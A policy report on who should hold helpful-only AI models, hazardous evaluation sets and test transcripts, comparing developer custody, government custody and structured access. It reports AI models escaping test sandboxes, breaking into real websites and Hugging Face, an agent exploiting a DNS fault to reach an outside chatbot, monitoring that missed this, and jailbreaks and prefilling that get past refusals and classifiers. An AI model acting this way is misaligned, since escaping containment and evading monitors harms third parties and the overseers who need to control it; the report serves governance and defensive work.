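# Who should hold unfiltered AI models and hazardous test sets used for safety testing

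## What unfiltered models and hazardous test sets are, and what it means to hold them

Unfiltered models and hazardous test sets are used in dangerous-capability testing, which measures whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or commit some other serious crime. An unfiltered model is any version of a model that runs without some or all of its safeguards against misuse. A hazardous test set is a collection of harmful prompts, expert questions, answer keys or tasks that testers use to measure a model's dangerous abilities or the strength of its safeguards. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) use both, as do government institutes and third-party evaluators, which are organisations independent of the developer that test its models.

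Both materials could do harm in the wrong hands, so their custody matters: where they should be kept, who may use them, and when they should be deleted. A leak happens when people get hazardous material, or access to it, without authorisation. How much a leak matters depends on its added danger, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with public models and published information. An escape happens when a model under test acts on systems outside the test environment, as OpenAI and Anthropic models did in incidents the companies disclosed in July 2026.

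### Why testers need a model that does not refuse

Developers train their released models to decline dangerous requests. If a model declines a question about growing a virus, a tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. This matters because users find jailbreaks, phrasings that get round the safeguards, and a thief with a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can train the refusals away. A tester who counts refusals as inability could therefore judge a dangerous model to be safe.

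Blocking hazardous content can distort scores even on ordinary science tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran behind classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. The testing firm Vals AI gave it GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that the score was 93.18% when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals counted every block as a failure, which dropped the model from second place to 94th. Vals got refusals on almost all biology and cybersecurity questions. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes a similar pattern in the successor model, which nearly always declined tasks in pathogen biology.

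Refusals can also hide a model's abilities in laboratory research. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that after researchers pruned models by deleting some of their weights, a few refused almost everything, even requests to explain why a text was harmful. The researchers could not tell whether these models had lost the abilities or still had them behind what they call a "refusal gate". To get around this, they used prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply.

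Not every safety test needs the most hazardous kind of model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, it used a model without refusal training for expert probing and for tests about known biological weapons. It ran its sequence-design tests, which involve predicting how RNA and viral shells behave, on the finished model because refusals did not lower those scores.

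### Kinds of unfiltered model

A released model has several safeguards. Safety training changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline harmful requests. The developer also adds safeguards outside the model, including a system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), classifiers, and monitoring of users' activity. Testers can remove these outer safeguards and keep the safety training, or they can use a version of the model that never had the training.

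A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that developers create such models in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. A reduced-safeguard model keeps some or all of its safety training but runs without external filters or is made to refuse less, for instance by using a permissive system prompt or prefilling the start of its reply.

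According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Claude models in the tests concerned ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but had kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models in its own incident lacked the company's deployed cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review. Custody of a model with its classifiers switched off differs from custody of a helpful-only model. Switching off a classifier changes a setting on the developer's servers and creates no new file, so the developer has to guard the account that reaches the unscreened model. A helpful-only model is a separate set of weights, and somebody has to store it, track its copies and eventually erase it.

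Developers' own wording can be loose, so the word "unfiltered" alone is not enough to infer what a model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights, describes Mythos as having "no safeguards" in one passage and "more permissive safeguards" in another. It reserves a third description, a version without any safeguards, for the helpful-only model.

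Tests on a helpful-only model are also imperfect evidence of what the released model can do. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic expected the helpful-only version and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but had not compared them directly.

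### Kinds of hazardous test set

The simplest test set is a list of prompts that ask for harm. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a set of thousands of queries in six languages, each showing clear criminal intent, and a second model that judges whether the answers properly refuse. xAI then added jailbreaks to the same queries and ran them again. An ill-intentioned person could think up most of what the plain queries contain. The jailbreaks are more useful to such a person, because a working one gets the public product to answer harmful requests.

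Expert questions measure ability. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of virology problems that include images. Experts who took it averaged 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic also uses long tasks on the design of pathogen acquisition, built with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The hazard here is mainly in the answer key and the scoring rubric, where specialists describe what a correct solution contains. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives separate scorecards for abilities and refusals. A score of about 90% on a biology knowledge test is a reason for concern, while about 95% on a biology refusal test is reassuring.

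Cyber tasks are working computer environments rather than lists of questions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester sets up a small network, hides secret text on one machine and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic began in February 2025 with 40 such challenges and later added tests in which models look for previously unknown flaws. A successful answer to one of these later tests can be a usable attack on real software.

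Possessing some material is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. The refusal tests in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) cover requests to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. Storing those written requests is very different from storing the images that an unfiltered image model might produce in response, and a tester can break the law by running a test that produces such images.

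Testing also produces transcripts, the records of what testers asked and what the model did. A transcript can be more dangerous than the prompt that led to it, because it may contain the answer, which anyone can read without access to a model. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A transcript of an expert's session can therefore give a novice corrections that the novice could not have made. If a grader has marked the answers, the reader also learns which ones to trust. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that detailed transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in safeguards, or the scaffolding (supporting software) that makes a model more capable.

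### What custody consists of

"Having" an unfiltered model can mean holding its weights or only being able to query it. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines without a classifier screening its use, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer can't monitor or stop them. Someone who can only query the model sends prompts to the developer's machines and gets text back, so the developer can log, limit or end that use.

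Testers who query a developer's model expose their test questions to the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it store prompts and outputs for 30 days. OpenAI has given some evaluators zero data retention, meaning it does not keep what they send.

The questions and answers in a test set can also be held separately. An evaluator can send the questions to the developer's machines and keep the answer key, since the model needs only the questions. Keeping the test set secret helps keep scores meaningful, as well as protecting safety. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, points out that contamination complicates any fixed question bank, because a good score may reflect memory once the questions have entered a model's training data.

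When people assign custody, records are the easiest part to forget. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts class the outputs of its unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information, including work that the evaluator created with them. The developer can therefore have the legal right to control a transcript even when the evaluator has a copy on its own disk.

### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, according to how far an evaluator can see into the model and how much the developer discloses about it.

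| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts; read answers and written reasoning; try training snapshots and helpful-only variants; switch classifiers on and off | System prompt, safeguards and their performance, dual-use topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
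| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus retrain the model on custom data, change how it picks words, see the probabilities of those words and the classifiers' responses | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus read and alter the model's internal states, retrain it towards a custom objective, examine the classifiers directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, make-up of the training data, sets of adversarial prompts | More than 20 business days |

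Charnock and colleagues place helpful-only variants at AL1, the lowest level, although they note that a malicious evaluator could use one to assist a cyberattack. The levels measure how much an evaluator can see of a model's inner workings, and an evaluator who sees none of them can still converse with a model that refuses nothing. They chose the lowest level partly because they read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as calling for model versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

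Even AL3 does not require handing over a copy of the weights, since an evaluator can examine internal states through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) borrow the same three labels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, but they move raw written reasoning up to AL2 and include full access to the weights at AL3. This report uses the definitions of Charnock and colleagues.

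### One test from commissioning to deletion

A single safety test can involve several organisations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans.

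Suppose a developer, three months before a release, hires a small biosecurity firm to find out whether its new model helps a biology graduate plan work with a dangerous virus. The contract and related emails name the steps that worry the developer most, so they are the first sensitive material that could leak. The firm then pays four virologists to write sixty questions with an answer key and a rubric. Drafts accumulate on laptops and in shared folders, including questions the firm rejects as too dangerous to use. To set a human baseline, a dozen other experts take the test, and each remembers some of it afterward.

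Meanwhile the developer produces a helpful-only snapshot, a new file that an employee could copy or an intruder could steal. It then gives six testers a private connection to the model. An outsider could get in with a stolen password, or if someone leaves the connection open to the wrong network. Once testing begins, the testers' questions are stored in the developer's logs, and a careless engineer might include them in training data. A tester could also depart from the test plan and use the model for private ends. If the test gives the model tools and network access, the model could also escape.

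The most dangerous material spreads furthest during grading. The firm sends some transcripts to two outside specialists and, to save time, has another company's model grade the rest, which puts them on a third set of servers. The final report is a summary with the details blacked out, but a draft appendix quotes three answers in full.

Holding these materials rarely ends when the test does. The firm wants to keep the questions so that it can compare next year's model with this one, and the developer wants the transcripts in case a regulator asks. Accounts stay open after the project unless someone closes them, a risk that Hurel and colleagues list as "access persistence", and backups hold copies of files that everybody believes they have erased. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role needs, and logs of who opened what. Only the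 contract covers what people remember, and one excerpt that OpenAI has published lets confidentiality lapse after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, though a virology procedure may well stay dangerous for longer.

### Five answers to the custody question

Some people would leave unfiltered models and hazardous test sets with the developer, which already holds the weights and can avoid making further copies. Others would give them to a government body, which can use security clearances and secrecy law and has no product to sell. Some would approve many evaluators and give each its own access, because independent teams find what a single team overlooks. Others would publish test sets, and sometimes models, so that anyone can check the claims based on them. A final group thinks no single party should hold everything. They would run the evaluator's questions on the developer's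 model inside a protected computing environment where neither side can copy the other's material.

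## The case for leaving custody with the developer

A developer already holds the weights of any model it trains. If it sends a helpful-only version to a government laboratory or an evaluation firm, the recipient has a second copy to guard. Defenders of developer custody add that the developer has the most to lose from a theft, and that outsiders can test a helpful-only model on the developer's machines without receiving a copy.

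### Extra copies and extra doors

Suppose each holder of the weights has a chance p of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, a single holder gives a 2% chance and six holders give about 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, but extra holders raise the total for any p between 0 and 1, because the developer's own risk remains however many others join. A small evaluation firm may also have weaker security than a large AI company, which would make the extra copies riskier than the formula suggests. A single leak is enough to lose control of the weights, since nobody can recall copies that are already circulating.

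Giving more parties access to a model can cause harm even when no one makes another copy of it. OpenAI has described a cybersecurity test involving its models and Irregular, an outside evaluator. The models were told to find hidden information in a simulated environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the public internet. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials for it. Each additional test environment is another chance to make such a mistake, though developers make them too. OpenAI's own isolation failed in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face.

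Unlike other holders, developers have a commercial reason to guard the weights. A thief who copies a helpful-only model gets most of what the company paid to create, and a rival could add its own safety training and sell the result. A government laboratory that lost the same file would be embarrassed but would not lose its main product. However, strangers would bear most of the harm if a terrorist got the weights, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. It has even less commercial reason to protect transcripts and answer keys, which can be dangerous without being worth much to a competitor.

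Developer custody does not minimize the number of copies when outsiders write the test set. If a biosecurity firm writes sixty virology questions, it already holds a copy, and giving the developer the answer key creates a second. The developer could then also train on the test, deliberately or by accident. The case for developer custody is therefore strong for weights and the developer's own test sets, but weak for test sets that outsiders write.

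### How structured access works

Under structured access, outsiders use a model through an interface that the developer controls and never receive the weights. By default, OpenAI gives assessors access to models it intends for the public, and it provides a helpful-only model only when the evaluation requires one. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements first.

The developer then opens an account for each named tester that expires on the last planned day of testing. Each account allows only what the test requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege. For example, a virologist who will ask questions gets a chat window connected to one snapshot of the model, with no way to retrain it or reach other models. A log records which account sent each prompt and when, so the developer can notice a tester who departs from the plan or trace an answer that turns up elsewhere. After the test,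 the developer erases the snapshot or moves it into guarded storage.

These controls protect the weights much better than the answers. A tester can photograph a dangerous reply or remember it. Someone with enough replies could also train another model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation, although limits on the number of prompts make this harder. The log also conflicts with zero data retention. If the developer keeps no record, nobody can check afterwards what a tester asked the model to do.

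OpenAI used this kind of access to assess ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It invited a panel of specialists to take a helpful-only model through complete biological scenarios of their own design. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave usable step-by-step help and where it gave only summaries. The specialists did not need a copy of the weights to do this. Other organisations tested models with and without safety mitigations.

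Some safety tests require retraining a model, which takes more than chat access. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach a high level of biological or cyber ability. OpenAI did the retraining itself, because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary equipment and expertise. It then spent several weeks sharing its methods and records of test runs with outside assessors. They recommended changes, and where OpenAI did not adopt them, it published its reasons. This kept the retrained model at OpenAI, but the assessors could only review OpenAI's experiment and could not run their own.

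Outside evaluators can also work at the developer's offices. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay on devices that OpenAI supplies, with access to raw reasoning and to at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. These projects study whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend, not whether they know how to make weapons. But the same arrangement would suit a helpful-only model, because evaluators could test it without the weights leaving the developer.

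### Looser safeguards for vetted customers

Developers also run what they call trusted-access programmes, which let some customers use models with fewer safeguards for their own work, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example, because they share one underlying model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier on Fable 5, the general-use version, passes blocked cyber requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted for vetted cyber defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme.

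This division lets Anthropic serve both groups without sending the weights to either, but it makes the stricter product less useful. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, Anthropic strengthened Fable's classifier. It said the new version blocked the technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Defenders whose work the classifier keeps interrupting have a good reason to apply for Mythos. But each new customer adds staff accounts that somebody could steal or misuse, and a leak involving Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had already occurred in April 2026.

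Anthropic holds the weights of Mythos 5, but it does not decide alone who may use the model. When Mythos 5 returned in June 2026 after a US export order had taken it offline, the government approved the first organisations to regain access. They were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and Nordqvist reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were expected to qualify, many of them Fortune 500 firms. The government had not published details of how it selected them, so other applicants could not tell what they had to prove. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for other members of Glasswing, including foreign ones.

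OpenAI runs similar programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, and restricts both to specialists who pass its vetting. Its *Preparedness Framework* contains its internal rules for setting safeguards. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends how strong a model's safeguards should be, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process settles how a model may be released, but not whether a particular laboratory should have an account. Sensible criteria for individual applicants would include a verified identity, a defensive or scientific purpose, and adequate security. A developer that earns money from each approved customer has a reason to apply such criteria leniently.

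### Who may run unfiltered models inside the company

A developer that keeps custody of a model still has to decide which employees and automated agents may run it. OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face break-in and published them on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them in detail. The rules divide how a model is handled into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and require a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

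During research, OpenAI keeps frontier training off the internet with three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. These barriers do not rely on the model behaving well, and OpenAI tests them by having teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through. The company also monitors all use of frontier models at this stage. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the job automatically.

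OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, and frontier models stop if Control Room fails. This is an advantage of central custody, because OpenAI could not do the same to a copy on somebody else's computers. However, the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a fault in the internet address lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

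Ordinary employees get a model at the second stage, internal deployment, when it leaves the isolated research environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before that, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier work in its coding tool, Codex. It also installs the classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same configuration that the public gets, so an engineer who uses the new model for everyday work is using a filtered one. By default, Codex users must also run a program called Auto-Review, which sends actions that look risky back to them for a decision.

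According to 日本時事新聞, these rules depend on the stage a model has reached, not an employee's job. That leaves a gap for helpful-only models, which somebody has to run during research. A stricter custody rule would name the people who may start such a model, require a colleague's approval, and record when each session ends.

Automated agents need similar limits, because a researcher with permission to start one job may set thousands of agents to work. OpenAI used 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and nobody can check each action in a run that size. A single agent can also cause trouble if it works for long enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company had not anticipated in its tests, even though few staff were using it. OpenAI withdrew access and restored it only after adding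 monitoring that follows an agent's whole sequence of actions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts. These standards look demanding, but OpenAI writes them, applies them and judges whether it has met them.

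### The conflict of interest

A developer that controls access to its model has considerable control over what outsiders can discover about it. It can choose the testers, decide what they see and for how long, and review what they publish. It also wants to release the model, and a bad result could delay that. Even an honest company may give the benefit of the doubt to a product its revenue depends on.

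The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments show how much control a developer can keep. Transluce agreed that OpenAI would approve Transluce's staff in advance, decide on any requests for further access, and receive the report before publication, when it could request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which are the models outside readers have the least experience with. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full version.

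A developer that decides when testing starts can leave the riskiest period of development unexamined, even if it hides nothing from the testers it admits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) complains that outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that tests at that point could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

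In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that their access falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce, one of the partners, says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. By 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) had reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

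Defenders of developer custody can point to several protections. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's result, and Transluce is taking no payment. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. That makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result, because the public still learns something useful when an evaluator says that it could not reach a conclusion and explains why.

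A better reply is that storing the weights and controlling the test are separate powers. A regulator or an independent body could choose the evaluators, guarantee them a minimum period of access, and let them publish without the developer's approval, while the model stayed on the developer's servers. The conflict of interest is a good reason to take those decisions away from the developer, but not in itself a reason to make another copy of the weights. Even an independently chosen evaluator would still have to trust the developer about which model is being tested, because someone sending prompts to a remote server cannot easily tell whether the model that answers is the one the developer uses.

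### Safeguards that are off, and models that never come out

Keeping a model inside the company does little good if the company runs it carelessly. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters on 29 September 2026 that models inside AI companies often have had little safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan called missing cyber safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not cite a specific case. Chan also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release reflect how they actually use their models.

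The incidents disclosed in July 2026 support part of this, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were both running with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic's broke into three companies' systems. OpenAI reduced its safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. That purpose justifies switching off refusals and classifiers, but not weak isolation or missing monitoring, because a monitor can watch a model without blocking its answers. OpenAI's decision to monitor all use of frontier models in research directly answers Chan's complaint if the company keeps to it and the monitoring works, but its monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident.

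A further objection concerns the law. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Hugging Face incident supports this because, according to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it.

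OpenAI accepts some role for the law, and has asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control and to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment. Toh's argument implies that rules should also cover models that won't be deployed. Such rules could leave the weights with the developer and still require it to monitor internal use, report escapes, and let inspectors see who has been running its unfiltered models.

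## The case for a government custodian

Besides inspecting developers, a government could run unfiltered models itself, write the test questions and keep the results. Supporters want to avoid the developer's conflict of interest. They can also point out that for some weapons, only the state may lawfully hold the knowledge needed to mark the answers.

### What a public body can offer

A government testing agency has no model to sell, so a bad result does not cost it revenue, though it may still have reasons to be lenient because governments often want their own country's companies to win. The agency can vet staff for security clearances and test models in buildings and on networks designed for classified work. Secrecy law still binds cleared officials after they leave, whereas most confidentiality obligations in the contract excerpt OpenAI published lapse after two years.

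A public tester can also test every company's model on the same private questions. When each developer writes its own test, a difference in scores may reflect the questions more than the models. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Developers of both kinds of model have a commercial interest in how large the gap appears, so an estimate is more credible from a body that sells neither.

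A common test set is also harder to keep private, because querying six companies' models exposes the test to all six. The agency must either trust every company not to store the questions or run the models on its own machines, which requires copies of the weights.

### The American arrangement

The main American testing body is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic became partners in 2024. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward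 safety* (2026) described those partnerships as "ongoing", with updated terms.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. Staff from other agencies may take part. They also send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the centre's group of national security experts from across government. This lets a small office draw on specialists it could never hire, but it also brings more people into contact with an unfiltered model.

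A second arrangement gives a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

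The order is mainly about cyber abilities, so it does little for biological or chemical testing. The review also leaves out open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports, citing Axios, that the review will apply only to models whose developers keep tight control of them. This gap is odd in a programme that tests models before release, because a developer can later withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one.

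### The British arrangement

The UK institute, founded in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. It has tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Early on, it said that to test a model reliably it needed a helpful-only version alongside the version the public would get, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to retrain the model through the developer's interface. It also said it needed enough time to check its results, technical discussions with the developer's staff, and guarantees that developers would not log its tests.

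Nothing on this list requires the weights to leave the developer. To retrain a model through an interface, the institute supplies examples and the developer's machines alter the model. To save time, the institute also considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one due for release. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar a proxy must be.

The institute could ask developers for access to their models, but it had no guarantee of getting it. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a House of Commons committee was concerned by press accounts that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release, despite promises made at the 2023 AI safety summit.

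### What the agencies actually hold

People often talk about government testing as though officials had a vault full of models. The public record supports something more modest.

| Body | Unfiltered models | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Models with reduced or removed safeguards; NIST's notice does not specify whether the centre gets weights or only query access | Its own evaluations, some in classified environments |
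| NSA (US) | Access for up to 30 days under a voluntary framework, in a form the order leaves open | A classified cyber benchmark |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Requested helpful-only models and retraining through the developer's interface, neither of which needs a copy of the weights | Its own tests, which it wants developers not to log |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (US) | Claude models in a top secret environment | Classified weapons knowledge and a shareable list of warning signs |

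The order calls for access to be protected against insider risk, but this doesn't settle whether staff could copy the model or only query it. Such protections would matter most if staff could copy the model, but an insider can also misuse a query account. The question hardly arises for open-weight models, since any agency can download them.

### Nuclear weapons

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is the clearest case for state custody because a private company cannot legally hold much of the information involved. If Claude gives a plausible description of a bomb component, Anthropic's staff can't tell whether it is right, and people who know the answer are not allowed to tell them. The question itself could also reveal a secret if it names the part of the design that matters.

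The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. Top secret environments are cut off from ordinary networks, so a copy of the weights presumably had to run inside. The extra copy was a risk worth accepting, because the alternative was to send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers.

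After a year of testing, the NNSA turned what the experts had learned into a list of nuclear risk indicators for Anthropic to use. These are signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and withheld the information that had to remain classified. Anthropic could not give the agency its users' conversations.

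Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. To test it, the company generated new prompts in the style of examples from the NNSA, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked each label. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process. This produced a usable test set without exchanging weapons secrets or private conversations.

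The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so if there were just over 300 in total, only about 80 were benign. With no errors in 80 attempts, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3 or 4%, which would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where nearly every conversation is harmless. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

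This test measures a safeguard, not the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic's account gives scores for the classifier but does not report how much Claude knew about building a weapon, which only cleared experts could judge. A shareable test set can therefore help a company block dangerous conversations, but it cannot replace the classified test.

The same argument may not extend to biology and chemistry. Much of the dangerous knowledge in those fields is held by university scientists and appears in journals, so private groups can write and mark the questions. Governments already rely on these groups. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI published to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. A state custodian might still store such material more safely than a small firm,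 but experts outside government would also understand it.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The UK institute can suddenly lose access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American agencies had tested them. The reason an official gave Politico was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, the administration had reportedly changed its mind (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the interruption lasted 17 days and that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models.

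The seventeen days matter because an institute that misses that period can still study the model, but only after customers have started using it.

One answer is to require companies by law to give the institute access to their models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Such a law would give the institute more authority over companies that want British customers. But the committee notes that most leading models come from firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model and the British government required it to, the company would probably obey the US government.

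The US government has more leverage over its own companies, although its framework is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part, or that the review could be too short to find the risks. In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to restrict a release, and that Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". Voluntary access gives the public no guarantee that testing will happen and companies little protection from official pressure. A statute setting out the government's powers and their limits would help with both problems.

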